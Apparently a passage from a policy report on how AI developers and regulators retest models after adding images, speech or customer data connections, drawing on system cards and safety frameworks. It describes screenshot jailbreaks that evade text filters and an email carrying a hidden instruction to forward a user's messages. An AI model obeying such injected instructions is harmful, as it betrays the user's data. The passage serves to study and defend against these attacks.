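A third reply is that the restriction makes advance approval defensible. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not general permission for a device to learn by itself, acquire new uses or have its model replaced freely. FDA can judge a test for breathing recordings only if someone has described the recordings and the test. The risks of an unforeseen modality have not been assessed, and a new submission is the appropriate place to assess them.

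This last reply is convincing for new modalities. The criticism is stronger for new sources, because a hospital may buy a scanner that no plan mentions and the risk may be small. Manufacturers can avoid much of this problem if they specify equipment by its properties, as in the smartphone example. They still have to test each new device, because the specifications may omit a property that matters.

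The opposite concern is that a plan may permit too much. Khan and Saeed note that the EU AI Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe its planned changes, so assessors in different countries might disagree about how broad a description to accept.

Even a precise plan authorises versions that don't exist yet. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that neither the US nor the EU rules explicitly address how often the planned retraining would produce an unacceptable version. That rate matters because any test can pass a bad version. Suppose a test passes 80% of good versions and 2.5% of bad ones. If a fifth of retrained versions are bad, fewer than 1% of those that pass will be bad. If four-fifths are bad, 11% of those that pass will be, with the same test and margin.

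A manufacturer could estimate how often a change goes wrong by retraining the model several times before applying for authorisation, using different random starting points and different samples of patients. This mainly takes computing time for routine retraining, but it isn't possible for a modality the manufacturer hasn't collected yet. The regulator would then have to authorise the change without that estimate.

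## How developers of general-purpose models retest after adding modalities

A general-purpose chatbot usually has no authorised change plan, so its developer decides what to retest when adding images or sound. Developers publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. These cards are the best public record of what a company retested, but the company chooses the tests, runs most of them itself and often doesn't report how many cases each test included.

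### Image input for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 for text in March 2023 and made image input widely available that September. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers the image release. OpenAI had trained the model on both text and images in 2022, so the network could already process images before the product accepted them.

OpenAI converted its old text tests to use images in two ways. In prompts about self-harm and erotic or violent material, it replaced up to two words with pictures, such as a knife for "kill". It also made screenshots of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. Filters that search typed text can't read a screenshot, so OpenAI added software that extracts the words from an image and runs the usual checks on them. The model and a separate refusal system together met the company's target of refusing 100% of a set of screenshots containing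 requests that the model should refuse. OpenAI also reports that the model refused typed requests as well as its base language model did, but gives no figures.

Other risks had no text version. To test whether the model would identify people, OpenAI used photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees. After training, the model refused more than 98% of these requests and never named the right person. OpenAI also tested whether the model could work out where a photograph was taken, solve CAPTCHAs, and make unfounded guesses about people, such as which of two strangers is more dangerous. The model refused all the requests for unfounded guesses and 97.2% of those for illicit advice.

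The 97.2% score may be too optimistic. OpenAI had trained the model on harmful prompts in which pictures replaced some of the words. If OpenAI made the test prompts the same way, as seems likely, the score partly measures how well the model learned that pattern. Every converted prompt also starts as a harmful sentence, so this method would never produce the earlier example, in which a harmless question about the warmest place to put cold hands is sent with a photograph of a fire.

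Early users revealed problems that converted tests could not. In a pilot with blind and partially sighted people, one tester reported that the model had confidently described a menu item that wasn't there. OpenAI also learned what people would ask by sampling prompts from more than 1,000 other early users. A fifth of those prompts were general questions about what or who was in an image, and some users wanted a diagnosis or advice on medicines.

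OpenAI focused its new testing on only some risks. For weapons and self-replication, it carried over GPT-4's assessment because it judged that image input doesn't meaningfully change what the model can do in those areas. But its outside testers found that the model could extract complex information from specialised scientific images, and OpenAI acknowledged that this might look useful for making illicit chemicals. The model was also unreliable and misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures. These errors were a fair reason for a light check in 2023, but they don't justify one for a later model that reads such drawings correctly.

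### Speech for GPT-4o

GPT-4o uses one network for text, images and sound. OpenAI released it with text output first, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how the company then prepared its voice mode. More than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, looked for problems in four rounds. To measure the model's behavior, OpenAI used a text-to-speech program to read existing text prompts aloud, then scored transcripts of the spoken answers.

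The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time with typed prompts and 93% with spoken ones. It avoided wrongful refusals 81% of the time with typed prompts and 82% with spoken ones. OpenAI describes this as strong transfer from text to audio, which agrees with the research on spoken refusals. Still, unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7%, and the published results don't include the number of prompts. Suppose there were 1,000 prompts, and the model answered 40 safely only when typed and 20 only when spoken. By the earlier formula for paired cases, the true drop in safe answers could be as large as 3.5 points. Speech would then pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin but fail one with a 3-point margin.

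For the new risks, OpenAI compared an early version of the model with the one it released.

| Test | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a person from their voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identifies the speaker when it should, as with a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
| Responds properly to questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

Without the second row, nobody could have seen that the released model still failed on 17% of the requests it should have answered.

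The model could also imitate voices, and in rare cases during testing it unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's. OpenAI trained it to use a few preset voices and added a separate classifier that blocks the output if the voice changes. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change, and 4% to 5% of its warnings were false. OpenAI had to run these tests on the audio itself, because a transcript doesn't show what the voice sounds like.

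Most of OpenAI's tests for severe risks used only text, but its persuasion tests also used voice. In a study with more than 3,800 people, AI voice recordings shifted political opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and AI conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the voice mode as low risk for persuasion and text as just inside the medium range.

### What a synthetic voice leaves out

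Let *t* be the words of a request and *s* everything else about the sound, such as tone, accent and background noise. A text test read aloud by a synthetic voice keeps *s* nearly fixed at some clear voice s₀, so it estimates the first of these risks when users face the second:

R_test = E[ℓ(f(t, s₀))]

R_use = E[ℓ(f(t, s))]

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 7% of harmful requests in clear recordings and 15% in noisy ones. If 30% of real harmful requests are noisy, the overall rate is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 15 = 9.4%, but a test using only clear recordings would give 7%.

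OpenAI acknowledges this weakness and says its tests may not capture intonation, background noise or other people speaking at the same time. It also saw anecdotal evidence that the model's safeguards weakened with poor recordings, echoes and interruptions, but didn't publish how often this happened. Some text, such as equations and computer code, doesn't work as speech. When the model fails a test, the cause may be the program that read the prompt aloud.

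OpenAI partly covered accents. It generated test speech from 27 voice samples of speakers from many countries, and compared the results with those for three of its standard voices. Safe behaviour did not vary between voices, and scores on knowledge and common sense were only slightly lower with the 27 samples. But the test speech was synthetic, and the samples were all in English.

Relying on transcripts causes a similar problem for safeguards on deployed models. OpenAI's filters checked transcripts of what the user and the model said. Such a filter can't detect from the words alone that the person asking how to replace a light bulb is a child.

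### Two voice models in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI replaced its voice models with GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) explains that the models listen and respond continuously, without waiting for the user's turn to end. They can also pass difficult work to another model. These releases changed how the product handles pauses and interruptions, which the 2024 tests had barely covered. They did not add a modality, since speech was already an input.

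This time, OpenAI also built a test from real recordings that users had agreed to share. The table shows safety scores for each old model and its replacement, where higher is better.

| Subject | Real recordings, main model | Real recordings, mini | Synthetic speech, main model | Synthetic speech, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 74% → 97% | 60% → 94% | 63% → 97% | 63% → 97% |
| Self-harm | 89% → 96% | 81% → 92% | 72% → 98% | 71% → 96% |
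| Mental health | 90% → 90% | 78% → 84% | 57% → 84% | 47% → 81% |
| Emotional reliance | 88% → 82% | 78% → 78% | 72% → 91% | 72% → 89% |
| Sexual content | 96% → 97% | 97% → 95% | 76% → 97% | 85% → 95% |
| Personal data | 96% → 96% | 95% → 95% | 90% → 97% | 79% → 97% |

On emotional reliance, which concerns users who become dependent on the chatbot, the main model gained 19 points with synthetic speech and lost 6 with real recordings. A developer that tested only with synthetic speech would have reported a clear improvement. The difference between synthetic and real voices may not explain the gap. OpenAI notes that real conversations tend to be longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep pushing for an unsafe answer.

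It is also unclear how much of the real audio the test used. OpenAI says it transcribes the recordings, generates the model's response and then evaluates that response. If the model received only the transcript, this test left out tone and noise as well.

OpenAI adds that the 6-point drop is not statistically significant. But if a 95% confidence interval centred on a 6-point drop includes zero, it also extends to a drop of at least 12 points.

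The choice of cases also favours the new models, because OpenAI built the real-recording test around cases where the old ones were not yet giving ideal responses. Suppose two versions each mishandle 100 of 1,000 requests, with 50 failures in common. On the old version's 100 failures, the new one gets 50 right and looks far better, although the two are equally safe overall. OpenAI can't have used only outright failures, since the old models' scores are well above zero. Gains as large as those on illicit behaviour are probably real. But a test like this contains few requests that the old model handled well, and new faults would show up on those requests.

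OpenAI's 2026 results don't include a rate of wrongful refusals, which it reported in 2024, or a comparison between speech and text. Testers tried distorted audio, childlike voices and impersonation, but OpenAI didn't publish rates for those tests either. It also skipped its tests of whether the models could speed up AI research, because both are less capable than its text model GPT-5.5 Thinking. Skipping tests for that reason is reasonable for a dangerous ability, which a weaker model is unlikely to have, but the LLaMA-2 experiment showed that it wouldn't work for refusals.

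### Whether a new modality triggers a new evaluation

The leading developers also publish frameworks for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set out when each company will reassess a model. OpenAI has two frameworks, the main *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and EU rules.

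| Developer | When it assesses risk again | Role of a new modality |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Before the first release of a new frontier model; for later versions, if new or stronger capabilities could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | One of several characteristics it considers when judging whether capabilities have changed |
| Anthropic | In a risk report every three to six months; in between, when it releases a significantly more capable model | Not mentioned in the rules on timing |
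| OpenAI | At each release its framework covers; also if something undermines the reasons for accepting the risk, with a check every six months | Not mentioned among its examples |

Adding a modality does not by itself meet any of these conditions for retesting. They depend mainly on greater capability, and for Anthropic and OpenAI also on elapsed time. Training compute matters less directly, through the laws behind OpenAI's second framework, which use it to help define which models are covered.

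Google DeepMind comes closest to a modality rule. After each round of later-stage training, it checks whether a model has meaningful new capabilities, considering its modality, size, origin and benchmark scores. Image input would probably count as a new capability. But a full assessment is required only if the capability increase could also undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. If those reasons depend on the model's refusals, image training could undermine them by weakening the refusals without increasing any dangerous capability. Under a strict reading of the condition, that would not trigger a full assessment.

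Reviewing models on a timetable can delay the review of a new modality. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, covers all its publicly deployed models in each risk report, so a new modality would eventually be reviewed. But if the company added a modality just after publishing a report and judged that the model was not significantly more capable, the next report could be six months away. A system card might appear sooner, since Anthropic publishes system cards with new models.

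These frameworks leave out most of the problems described in OpenAI's system cards. Identifying a stranger from a photograph or responding badly to a distressed caller can do serious harm, but not on the scale the frameworks address. OpenAI has retested for such problems even though its framework doesn't require it to, so it could do less retesting next time without violating the framework.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Reviews at each stage could cover a new modality without mentioning it, as long as adding one to a released model counts as a new release.

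### EU duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has extra requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code, a developer writes a Model Report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

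OpenAI says it will update that report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are a serious incident, further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, and uses or integrations that materially increase risk. Every six months, it also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

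A new modality therefore requires an updated report only if it affects one of the systemic risks. Speech is most likely to affect the risk of harmful manipulation, because a voice may persuade or comfort people in ways that text does not. OpenAI's methods are also least developed for this risk. It calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand, which for a voice feature would mean detecting manipulation after people had already been exposed to it.

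A company that modifies someone else's model can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. In July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission set an indicative threshold for such modifications of more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Adding a modality rarely takes that much. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, another company would have to train the whole model on about 5 trillion more to exceed the threshold. A million image examples of 1,000 tokens each come to 1 billion tokens, or 0.007% of the original training tokens.

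Compute is a poor measure of this risk, because training a model on images can weaken its refusals even when the compute used is far below the threshold. The EU rule on substantial modifications fits added modalities better but applies only to high-risk systems.

### Data connections that customers add

Many customers connect a model to their own data, such as email, company files or live sensors. Software fetches the relevant items and adds them to the model's input along with the user's question. This changes the model's input distribution even though nobody retrains the model.

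Adding a new source of text is normally the mildest kind of change, but a mailbox lets strangers write part of the model's input. An email can contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's other messages, and a model that can also send email might follow it. Attachments can include photographs and scans, so connecting one mailbox may add several combinations of inputs. A sensor's readings usually reach a language model as numbers in text, where a faulty reading looks like any other number.

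Developers can test for some of this in advance. Google DeepMind tries to assess the systems others are likely to build with its models, including systems with added tools. OpenAI treats its one-time measurements of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound, partly because better surrounding software can bring out more capability. It also plans to reassess the cybersecurity safeguards of the GPT-Live models before giving them more tools. But that plan covers tools OpenAI enables, and OpenAI's condition for updating a Model Report refers to integrations into its own systems. A customer that connects a private database may not trigger a reassessment or an updated report.

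Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced clearer requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and new controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously. The policy took effect on 12 November. Such rules can limit what a customer does with a sensor or a robot, but someone still has to test whether the model works with that customer's data.

EU law doesn't make the customer a provider of the model either, since connecting data uses no training compute. The customer may still have duties for the system it builds, especially if the use is high-risk.

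In practice, the customer has to do much of the retesting, because only the customer has the data. The developer should test each type of connection it offers, publish the results and warn customers before it changes the model. The customer can then focus on what is specific to its own inputs.

| Connection | What can go wrong | Test for the customer to run |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The model follows instructions from a stranger | Past messages, some with harmless planted instructions |
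| Company files | The model uses an old draft or reveals a private record | Questions with a known current answer, asked from accounts with different access rights |
| Live sensor | The model trusts a faulty or delayed reading | Recorded data with gaps, faults and delays added |

A small test can't rule out rare failures. Suppose a company plants instructions in 100 emails and the model follows none of them. The true failure rate could still be about 3%. If the model handles 500 emails a day and one in 1,000 contains a hostile instruction, it receives one such email about every two days. At a 3% failure rate, it would follow a hostile instruction about every 67 days, or more often if senders learn which wording works. So the company should also limit what the model can do, for example by requiring a person to approve any message it sends outside the company.

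Small customers may be unable to run even these tests. For example, a dental practice that connects its appointment mailbox with two clicks is unlikely to write 100 hostile test emails first. The developer is much better placed to test connections this simple, and could supply a set of test messages that runs before the connection goes live.
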